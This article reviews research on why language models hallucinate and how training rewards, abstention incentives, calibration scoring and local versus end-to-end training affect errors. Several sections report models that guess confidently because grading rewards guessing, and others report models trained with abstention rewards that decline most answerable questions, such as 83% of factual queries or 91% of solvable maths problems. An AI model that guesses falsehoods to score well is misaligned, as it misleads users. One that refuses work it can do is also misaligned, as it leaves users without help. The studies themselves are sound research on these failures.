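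The experiment shows that a model can learn chosen facts exactly, but it is weak evidence that this prevents hallucination in general. The paper supports its claims mainly with loss curves and six sample questions, and it doesn't derive the theoretical result announced in its abstract. In one sample, the model trained on random strings answered that a study had found that men have more ribs than women. A version trained on true answers also got this question wrong, so memorizing some facts did not prevent errors about others.

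The claim that memorization does no harm also conflicts with the results for PaLM 2-S. Keeping the original weights fixed may have protected the older knowledge, but a drop of several percentage points could easily fail to show up in a few sample answers.

Exact learning is expensive, too. Li and colleagues estimate that training a model with 400 billion weights for 100 passes would take 350,000 chips about three months and use $68 million of electricity. Storage is also limited. At 3.6 bits per weight, a random string of 32 capital letters and digits needs about 46 weights. Lamini's alternative can add millions of small memory modules, and the network selects a few of them for each question. Li and colleagues describe this network as "trained end-to-end", with the original model frozen, so their remedy still uses end-to-end training.

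### Wrong answers about known facts

Some errors occur even when the model has learned the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave two names and a description that fitted both people, followed by a fact that ruled one out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. Hu, Tong and colleagues also asked separately about the decisive fact for each scientist. The models had no web access.

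| Model and setting | Error rate | Error rate when both facts known | Share of errors made with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high reasoning | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
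| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |

Gemini's low rates aren't fully comparable with the others, because Gemini helped write the questions. The last column is high partly because the models had learned both facts for most questions. GPT-5.2 with low reasoning was still wrong less often when it had learned both facts (7.9% of the time) than when it hadn't (34.5%).

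When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. More reasoning also cut Claude's errors by about three quarters. Overfitting and underfitting describe how well a model's weights fit the data. They can't fully explain these errors, because a different prompt or more reasoning changed the error rate without further training.

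Models make similar mistakes when the prompt contains all the necessary information. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error by frequent associations, or shortcuts, that override the prompt. In the car wash example, the shortcut links short distances with walking. Their main theorem says, roughly:

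P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (frequency of the shortcut / frequency of the right association) × c

Here c compares how strongly each association leads to its answer, and the theorem assumes c is at least 1. So if the shortcut is 1,000 times as frequent in the training data, the wrong answer is at least about 1,000 times as likely.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the prompt doesn't shift the odds between the two candidates. If the decisive fact multiplied the odds in favor of the right candidate by 10,000, then by Bayes' rule the right answer would win by 10 to 1 despite the shortcut. Hu and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for candidates that rarely appear together in training text. They also have a more general version in which the prompt can shift the odds, but only up to a limit.

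Hu and colleagues couldn't measure the frequencies because the companies' training data are not public. They estimated fame from Wikipedia, and the results don't support a simple preference for common names. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning made errors on 8.2% of questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, compared with 13.5% otherwise, and the other configurations showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut instead links a particular person to an attribute, such as an award or institution. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

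### Recognizing a name without knowing the answer

Language models have internal features that track whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found them with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma 2 models, some features were active mainly for players, films, cities and songs that the model could recall facts about, and others mainly for those it could not. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

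The researchers found these features in the base model, but the features also affected the chat model made from it. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller chat model decline to answer nearly every question in a test about unfamiliar names, and in one case a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented details about a player who didn't exist. These changes were about twice the usual size of the model's internal state, so they show that the features can alter an answer, but not how much they normally do.

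A review of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a related mechanism, in which a model declines to answer by default, but features for known names suppress the refusal. A familiar name may suppress it even when the model hasn't learned the requested fact, and the model would then hallucinate an answer.

A model may detect that a name is unknown and still answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes an internal signal that perfectly separated invented names from real ones, yet made refusals less likely. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model was about to repeat the start of the invented name.

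### Where hallucination neurons come from

In *H-Neurons*, researchers at Tsinghua University looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They compared 1,000 questions that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten with 1,000 that it always got wrong. In each of six models, fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough to identify hallucinated answers with 70–84% accuracy on a general knowledge test, compared with 56–68% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, however, the selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were less accurate than random ones.

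*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that such neurons help predict hallucination in Gemma 3 4B, one of those six models, and in a related model, MedGemma 4B. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B were closely correlated with unselected neurons, so hallucination isn't uniquely located in the selected ones. Switching off the selected neurons lowered that model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Because the grading counted refusals as wrong, the drop doesn't show whether the model hallucinated more or abstained more.

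The Tsinghua researchers also tested when these neurons acquire their role. Classifiers trained on the finished chat models still predicted hallucination better than chance when applied to the base models, and post-training had changed the neurons' weights relatively little in most of the models. This suggests that the neurons acquire their role during pretraining, which the researchers attribute to next-word prediction. Cavus and colleagues didn't check this result because they tested only models after post-training. Pretraining and post-training both normally use end-to-end training, so the comparison is evidence about the stage of training but not about the effect of end-to-end gradients.

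## Why do hallucinations survive later training, and can the same training reduce them?

Training a model to predict text pushes it to guess. This pressure should matter less after post-training, because developers can choose what to reward, including "I don't know". Assistants still hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10, but an unhelpful "I don't know" may still score below a fair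 answer that contains hallucinations.

This part of the argument is plausible, but benchmark scores normally affect a model's weights only indirectly, by influencing which data, methods and models a developer keeps.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong because it declined most of the questions, but its accuracy was lower, at 16.0%. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, at 21.8%, but its errors rose to 76.7%, which is nearly ten more wrong answers for each additional right one.

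### A stated confidence target

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers. The instructions state a target t, and the test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. For a model with probability p of being right, the average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

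This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and one with an 80% chance scores 0.2. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this target, which would make it worth answering from about 67%.)

| Chance of being right | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
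| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The American SAT used to subtract points for wrong answers, and some newer tests of language models, such as AA-Omniscience, do too. The proposal is new in that it would state the penalty in the question and do so in mainstream benchmarks, since developers focus less on separate hallucination tests.

To see whether this would change a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from 2025. The model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also raised the other three models' scores.

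The safeguard also helped slightly when the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, but under a different procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty is therefore not enough if a model overestimates its chances of being right. Users also rarely state a confidence target, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that behaves well on such tests might still guess in ordinary conversation.

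### Changing only the reward

More direct evidence comes from experiments that keep gradient training but change what it rewards. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with two rewards. One gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Both versions used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

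The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average results across four sets of factual questions. "Retrieval" means the prompt included documents found by a search.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training, no retrieval | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way reward, no retrieval | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward, no retrieval | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Before this training, with retrieval | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
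| Two-way reward, with retrieval | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward, with retrieval | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without retrieval, the model was wrong on 63% of questions after one kind of training and on 21% after the other. Both versions started from the same weights and were trained end to end, and only the score for abstaining differed. The objective therefore has a large effect on the error rate, and end-to-end training can produce either rate. Every version used gradients, so the experiment can't show whether another way of computing the updates would also matter.

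The model trained with the three-way reward declined nearly half the questions without retrieval, and it gave fewer right answers than the model trained only for accuracy. But its wrong answers fell by more than its right answers did. On a set of hard questions that almost no version could answer, it declined 84.5% and got 15.5% wrong, while the accuracy-trained model was wrong nearly every time.

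Developers can also adjust how cautious the model becomes. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering pays off when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r, with these results on one of the question sets, with retrieval:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
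| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of trade-off and finds that moderate rewards for abstaining work best in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user states a risk level t and abstaining earns a reward of 2t − 1. With this reward in the formula above, answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t, as in the proposal for benchmarks.

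### When models learn to decline too much

A reward for abstaining can also go wrong. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with models trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and added their own method.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0% | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5% |
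| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0% | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6% | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6% | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5% |

With the three-way reward, Qwen declined 83% of the questions and lost about half its right answers. Gao and colleagues trace this to the start of training, when most of the groups that push the model towards or away from abstaining contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining then almost always earns more than the group's average reward, so the model becomes more cautious before it learns to answer better. In one run with small batches, Llama eventually declined every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, so it stopped learning.

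KARL rewards an abstention only if none of the sampled answers to that question is right, and penalizes it otherwise. In the first stage, the model is rewarded only for right answers on half the questions, which gives it time to improve. When the researchers used that simple reward for all the first-stage questions, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't bring abstention back, because there were no abstentions to reward.

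### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, using this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming certainty scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while stating a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.36. In general, the model scores highest by stating the true probability p, which gives an average of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

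Using squared error matters because a logarithmic penalty would give the model a reason to be wrong on purpose. Under that penalty, a guess with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Training for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.37. The combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, correctness training raised the calibration error slightly, from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46, while the combined reward lowered it to 0.21.

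After this training, about 38% of the answers to the original questions were still wrong, but a user can now discount the low-confidence ones or have a program withhold them. Whether that counts as less hallucination depends on whether a wrong answer labelled "30% sure" is still a falsehood presented as fact.

### Does training on reasoning make hallucination worse?

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that this training can make a model less likely to say that a problem has no answer. They trained four small models on competition mathematics and tested them on problems that lacked necessary information.

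In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original version, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number must be 7. Without that detail, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

After such training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 8% of the problems in one unanswerable set, down from 30%. The other models declined almost none. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" for those. The same model declined 85%, while its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on ordinary school problems and from 57% to 50% on problems from a harder competition. A smaller model specialized in mathematics barely declined more often until unanswerable problems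 made up 30% of its training data.

The Qwen model also declined to answer 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although the study trained it only on mathematics. But the study didn't test it on factual questions that do have answers, so we can't tell whether it recognised the unanswerable ones or had learned to decline nearly everything outside mathematics.

Damani and colleagues cite further studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than the models they came from. The effect isn't universal. In *DEEPO*, Zhuang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that for models that handle images and video, ordinary reward training improved results on two hallucination tests and slightly worsened them on a third.

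The results from KARL suggest why rewarding only right answers raises the error rate in some models and lowers it in others. The reward raises accuracy and eliminates abstention, so the error rate rises only if abstentions fall by more than right answers rise. Llama's abstentions fell by 6 points and its right answers rose by almost 18, so its errors fell. Qwen's abstentions fell by 32.5 points and its right answers rose by only 14, so its errors rose.

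### Questions that produce no gradient

GRPO and similar methods have a further weakness, which affects the errors a model makes most consistently. For each sampled answer, the program computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and two of eight samples are right. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the question contributes no gradient towards a better answer, however many false statements the samples contain.

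This signal is already zero before backpropagation starts, unlike a gradient that vanishes through depth. A network with one layer would therefore have the same problem, and so would a network trained in separate blocks on the same advantages.

Zhuang and colleagues measured how often every answer in a group was wrong. They sorted questions by semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. In the tenth of questions with the lowest entropy, 12% of groups were entirely wrong, compared with 63% in the tenth with the highest. To reduce this, they add a hint to high-entropy questions, giving the opening of a good solution without the final answer. Of the entirely wrong groups that received a hint, 60% then contained both right and wrong answers.

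The hints don't reach a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, because its entropy is low. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that every method that rewards only outcomes shares it. Even when the group contains a right answer, confident errors are harder to correct. For a choice between two words, the expected squared size of the gradient at the model's output is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This is 0.5 when the words are equally likely, but only about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%.

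A reward for abstaining helps with some of these questions. If seven samples are wrong and one is an abstention, the three-way reward gives the abstention an advantage of about 2.65, while a reward for right answers alone gives it zero. But if all eight samples are wrong, they all get −1 and the advantages are zero again. The model may still learn caution from other questions and apply it to this one, which is presumably how the three-way reward reduced errors on questions outside the training set.

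Training on written examples avoids the problem, because the cross-entropy loss on a supplied "I don't know" has a gradient even if the model would never have written that answer itself. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and supplied "I don't know" wherever all of them were wrong. The resulting model was far too cautious on some tasks. It declined to answer 91% of school mathematics problems, although it had solved 83% of them before this training.

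### Retrieval and tools

Developers can also give a model documents, a search engine or a calculator without changing how it is trained. Search helped on HalluHard, but retrieval alone doesn't always reduce errors. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, retrieval raised the untrained Llama model's accuracy from 32% to 38% but left its error rate at about 54%, because the model also declined fewer questions. Training with the three-way reward cut the error rate to about 20% with or without retrieval, and adding retrieval then raised accuracy by 13 percentage points.

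Some facts cannot be found by searching, such as the birthday of someone who never published it. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will therefore never reach 100%, whatever the model's size or search ability. If developers grade only for accuracy, guessing after a failed search can still raise a model's score.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a reward for declining to answer to models that search. It first estimates the probability p that the model answers a question correctly when it isn't allowed to decline, then sets the base reward for declining that question at 1 − p. If p is 0.8, declining earns 0.2 and trying earns 0.8 on average. If p is 0.1, declining earns 0.9. During training, the method also lowers the reward if the model starts to decline too often and raises it if the model starts to decline too rarely.

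## What happens when networks are trained without end-to-end gradients?

In 2006 and 2007, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues trained deep networks one layer at a time. They trained the first layer to capture the structure of unlabeled data, for example by compressing each image so that a decoder could rebuild it. They then froze that layer, used its outputs to train the second, and repeated the process for each layer above. This method is called greedy layer-wise pretraining because it optimizes each layer for its own task, without accounting for how later layers will use the output.

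The method mainly supplied good starting weights for end-to-end training. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) explain in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* that these starting weights became unnecessary once networks had batch normalization and residual connections.

Interest in separate training has since returned, mostly for practical reasons. Backpropagation has to keep every layer's outputs in memory until the gradient comes back, and no layer can update until all the layers above it have finished. Training the parts separately reduces both the memory use and the waiting.

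### Cutting the gradient

Modern local learning usually divides a network into a few blocks and trains them all at the same time. One training step works like this:

1. The input passes through all the blocks, exactly as in an ordinary network.
2. At each boundary, the program passes the numbers on but treats them as fixed data, so no slope can travel back across.
3. Each block except the last feeds its output into a small auxiliary network, or head, which makes its own prediction. The error of that prediction is the block's loss.
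4. Backpropagation adjusts each block and its head using only that loss. The last block uses the network's real output and the usual loss.

After training, the developer discards the heads, leaving an ordinary network. Local learning still uses gradients and backpropagation, but only within each block.

In the two-layer example from the start, the input and target are both 2, the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, and the network outputs 3. End-to-end training lowers w₁ because the output is too high. Without a gradient between the layers, the first layer learns from its own head, which multiplies the layer's result, 1, by a weight of 1. The head predicts 1, which is too low, so the slope for w₁ is −4 instead of 12. With a learning rate of 0.01, w₁ rises to 0.54, while w₂ falls to 2.98 as before. The network's output rises to about 3.22, and its loss rises from 1 to about 1.48.

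The loss can still reach zero later, because the second layer adapts to whatever the first one does. But *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates* (Laskin, Metz and colleagues, 2020) points out that local updates do not follow the gradient of the network's loss and are not guaranteed to reduce any single loss. The paper found that in a small image network, the local gradients pointed roughly downhill but differed more from the true gradient in layers further from the output.

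### Greedy InfoMax and Forward-Forward

Greedy InfoMax, the method that Löwe and colleagues used for their separately trained blocks without labels, replaces the prediction of a label with a matching task. The program cuts each photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 overlapping patches. From its encoding of one patch, a block must pick out the encoding of a patch further down the same photograph from among 16 random ones. The loss for one choice is:

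loss = −log(score of the true patch / sum of the scores of all candidates)

With 17 candidates, random guessing gives a loss of about 2.83. To get a lower loss, a block has to keep information that neighboring patches share, such as what object they belong to, and this information is also useful to later blocks. Training the first of three blocks on its own took 2.5 GB of memory, compared with 7.0 GB for all three together.

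Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, from 2022, goes further and gives every layer its own loss, without a head. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass, as *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains. One pass uses real data and the other uses corrupted or mismatched data. Each layer adjusts its weights to raise a number called goodness on the real data and lower it on the other. Goodness is usually the sum of the squares of the layer's outputs, and *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the resulting probability that the input is real:

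p(real) = σ(y₁² + y₂² + … − θ)

Here σ is the sigmoid and θ is a threshold. If a layer outputs 1, 2 and 2, its goodness is 9, and with a threshold of 7, the layer gives the input an 88% chance of being real. Before passing the outputs on, the program rescales them to a standard length, which here gives 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Otherwise the next layer could classify the input from the length of these outputs alone, without having to learn anything new.

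Forward-Forward performs worse than backpropagation, and its theory is unfinished. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) notes that neither its sum of squares nor its rescaling had been derived. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that methods using only forward passes have not yet reached language-model pretraining.

### Results on images

The simplest form of local learning trains each block on the labels through its own small classifier. Wang and colleagues did this with a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, then tried InfoPro, a better local loss they had developed.

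| Number of blocks | Test error, simple local loss | Test error, InfoPro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (end to end) | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 16.1% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 21.2% | 11.1% |
| 16 | 24.6% | 12.8% |

The error more than tripled with the simple loss, although the network stayed the same size. InfoPro removed most of that increase when there were few blocks.

Local learning can also match end-to-end training on larger image collections. Duan and Príncipe list ImageNet results for VGG networks, an older design without residual connections. A 13-layer network reached 67.8% accuracy when trained in four blocks and 66.6% end to end, while a 19-layer network reached 70.8% in two blocks and 69.7% end to end. End-to-end training may be at a disadvantage in these comparisons, since deep networks without residual connections are harder to train end to end. Yin and colleagues trained a 50-layer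 residual network and got 76.5% end to end, 76.2% with two blocks and 75.0% with four.

### Small language models in two or four blocks

Language is a harder test, because each head has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Moon and colleagues compared three kinds of head. The simplest processes each token's representation separately. The second adds a Transformer layer, so the head can also combine information from different tokens. In the third version, the head of the first block must also predict the token after next. The table shows how much higher the loss was with each version than with end-to-end training, in nats per token (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms).

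| Head | 125M weights, 2 blocks | 125M, 4 blocks | 400M, 2 blocks | 400M, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | +0.046 | +0.132 | +0.041 | +0.112 |
| With a Transformer layer | +0.028 | +0.078 | +0.032 | +0.075 |
| Also predicting two tokens ahead in the first block | +0.017 | +0.074 | +0.027 | +0.062 |

The best four-block version of the larger model had a loss of 2.480 instead of 2.418, so it typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 8.4% instead of 8.9%. Each result comes from a single run, but the loss varied by only about 0.0025 between runs that differed only in data order, far less than the gaps.

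In the four-block models, the first block's loss was nearly as low as the complete network's, and each later block reduced it only slightly. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia, meaning that each block learns to predict the next token itself and does little to produce representations that the next block can use.

They also tried a loss in the style of Greedy InfoMax, which did much worse on text, with a final loss of 7.33 against 2.77 for end-to-end training. Transformer representations encode each token's position, so a block could pick the right future representation by its position without learning anything about the content. When the researchers drew the wrong candidates from the same position in other texts, the blocks learned to recognize which document they were in instead. Combining this loss with ordinary next-token prediction still left a gap of 0.154, even with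 only two blocks.

In the larger model, four-block training reduced the memory needed per worker from 29.2 GiB to at most 15.8 GiB. Memory fell by less than three quarters because every worker also needs a head that covers the whole vocabulary. The best heads added 48% to the training computation. All models were trained on the same amount of text, but a fairer comparison would also give the end-to-end model that extra computation, which would presumably widen its lead.

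### Larger models with a shared output layer

Yin and colleagues trained larger models on 15 billion tokens. Their method, SOLO, changes only the last step of each head. Normally, each head learns its own large matrix for converting activations into token scores. In SOLO, all heads use a read-only copy of the matrix at the end of the network, taken from the previous training step. No gradient passes between blocks, but the copy gives the lower blocks some information about what the top of the network has learned, so they are less isolated than in ordinary local learning.

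In the next table, accuracy is the average over six tests, and memory is per GPU.

| Model | Blocks | WikiText perplexity | Accuracy | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340M | 1 (end to end) | 28.04 | 41.5% | 29.6 GB |
| 340M | 2 | 29.05 | 41.5% | 15.8 GB |
| 340M | 4 | 31.19 | 41.0% | 11.2 GB |
| 1.3B | 1 (end to end) | 21.61 | 45.9% | 48.9 GB |
| 1.3B | 2 | 22.29 | 45.4% | 32.7 GB |
| 1.3B | 4 | 23.59 | 45.0% | 20.9 GB |
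| 2B | 1 (end to end) | 20.93 | 46.1% | 48.0 GB |
| 2B | 2 | 21.57 | 45.8% | 42.9 GB |
| 2B | 4 | 22.21 | 45.3% | 26.7 GB |

Every locally trained model came within one percentage point of end-to-end training in average accuracy. With four blocks, the perplexity gap shrank from 11.2% to 6.1% as the models grew.

However, the accuracy figures understate the difference between the methods. On two of the six tests, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, all the models scored close to random guessing, so these tests can hardly reveal a difference. Without them, the gap between the 2-billion-weight model trained end to end and its four-block version grows from 0.8 to about 1.6 points. The four-block model fell furthest behind on LAMBADA, in which a model must use the wider context to predict the last word of a passage. It got 37.1% right, compared with 39.9% for the end-to-end model.

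Training in two blocks took 11–13% more computation per token than end-to-end training. Yin and colleagues did not try eight blocks, which would have taken 89% more in the smallest model. At 2 billion weights, the two-block version processed 53,000 tokens per second and the end-to-end version 62,000.

Local learning has a clearer advantage when each GPU holds a different part of the network. In a 96-layer model spread over eight GPUs, end-to-end training had to store activations for several batches until their gradients returned. SOLO cut that storage from 17.4 to 2.5 GB. Using the freed memory for larger batches made it up to 1.44 times as fast as the best of the basic standard schedules.

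In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) instead train each block to recover the right answer from a version with noise added. Their company, Spheroid Labs, wants to train models on computers scattered across the internet. The method reached a loss of 1.359 per byte of text, compared with about 1.32 for end-to-end training. A token usually covers several bytes, so this gap is larger than it looks next to the per-token figures for Moon's models. In short runs with about 12 layers, the loss fell steadily as blocks got larger, from 2.73 with one layer per block to 2.20 with four.

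### Why a gap remains

One explanation is that early blocks discard information that later blocks need. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training two extra networks on each layer's output, one to reconstruct the original image and the other to classify the object in it. In the end-to-end network, reconstruction gradually got worse in later layers while classification stayed equally accurate, so the network was discarding mostly irrelevant detail. With simple local losses, both reconstruction and classification got worse within the first few blocks.

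Suppose the first block is too small to tell cats from dogs but can tell animals from vehicles. It can lower its own loss by making that distinction sharper, even if it loses the texture of the fur in the process. A later block might have used the fur to separate cats from dogs, but it can't recover what the first block removed. InfoPro counters this by adding a reconstruction error to each early block's loss, so that the block also has to preserve the image:

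loss = λ₁ × reconstruction error + λ₂ × classification loss

The improvement in test error supports this explanation for images, but the evidence is weaker for text. Moon and colleagues caution that the nearly equal losses of their blocks don't show that any particular information has disappeared.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, offer a second explanation. In their account, the upper layers improve the lower ones during joint training, and they illustrate it with this target:

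x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The natural way to learn this target is for the lower layers to learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ and the upper layers to use that result to build the squared term. But if the lower layers train alone, they fit a degree-4 polynomial to the whole target. The squared term contains x₃, so they can reduce their error by mixing x₃ in, for example by learning (x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴. The upper layers then receive a feature in which x₁ and x₃ are already mixed.

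In joint training, the upper layers gradually learn the squared term. That leaves less error for the lower layers to account for, so their gradient pushes x₃ back out of the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction. They saw something similar in AlexNet, an early image network. They trained its first layer alone for 80 passes through the data, until it stopped improving, and its features improved again once they trained it together with the other layers.

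They prove that joint training succeeds for a restricted class of networks that compute squares at each layer and whose deeper layers contribute progressively less to the target. They don't believe layer-by-layer training can learn the same targets efficiently, but they don't prove that it must fail. Moon and colleagues overstate the result by describing this failure as proved.

The argument also applies mainly to layers trained with very simple heads. Allen-Zhu and Li exempt methods whose heads are deep networks, since such a head can make the corrections that the upper layers would otherwise make. This fits the language-model results. Adding a Transformer layer to the heads closed 22–41% of the gap in Moon's models. In Yin's smaller four-block test models, heads with three Transformer blocks reduced the perplexity gap from 8.6–13.5% to 2.7–5.2%. But a deeper head makes local learning more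 like end-to-end training and requires more computation.

Yin and colleagues give a more exact account of what a block loses. The gradient that reaches its output has three factors in each method:

end to end: Mᵀ × Wᵀ × δ

local: Jᵀ × Wₖᵀ × δₖ

The last factor, δ, is the error in the final predicted probabilities. The output matrix W translates this error into the network's internal numbers, and M contains the slopes of all the later layers. Local learning replaces all three factors with the error, output matrix and slopes of the block's own head. SOLO restores W, but with a delay of one step and an adjustable scale.

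In a model with 40 million weights, this raised the cosine between the local gradient and the true one from 0.52 to 0.70, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The heads also have to use the same internal code. Perplexity rose from about 70 to 77 when each head was given a differently rotated copy of the matrix, even though every copy contains the same information. The other two factors still differ, so some gap is to be expected.

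### The gradient path and underfitting

Local learning shortens the gradient's path. In a 24-layer model with four blocks and two-layer heads, the gradient passes through at most eight layers instead of 24. If vanishing gradients had seriously held back the early layers of these language models, the shorter path should have helped. Instead, local learning gave a higher loss in every comparison, and the loss was higher with four blocks than with two. Cutting the gradient has other drawbacks that could hide a small benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

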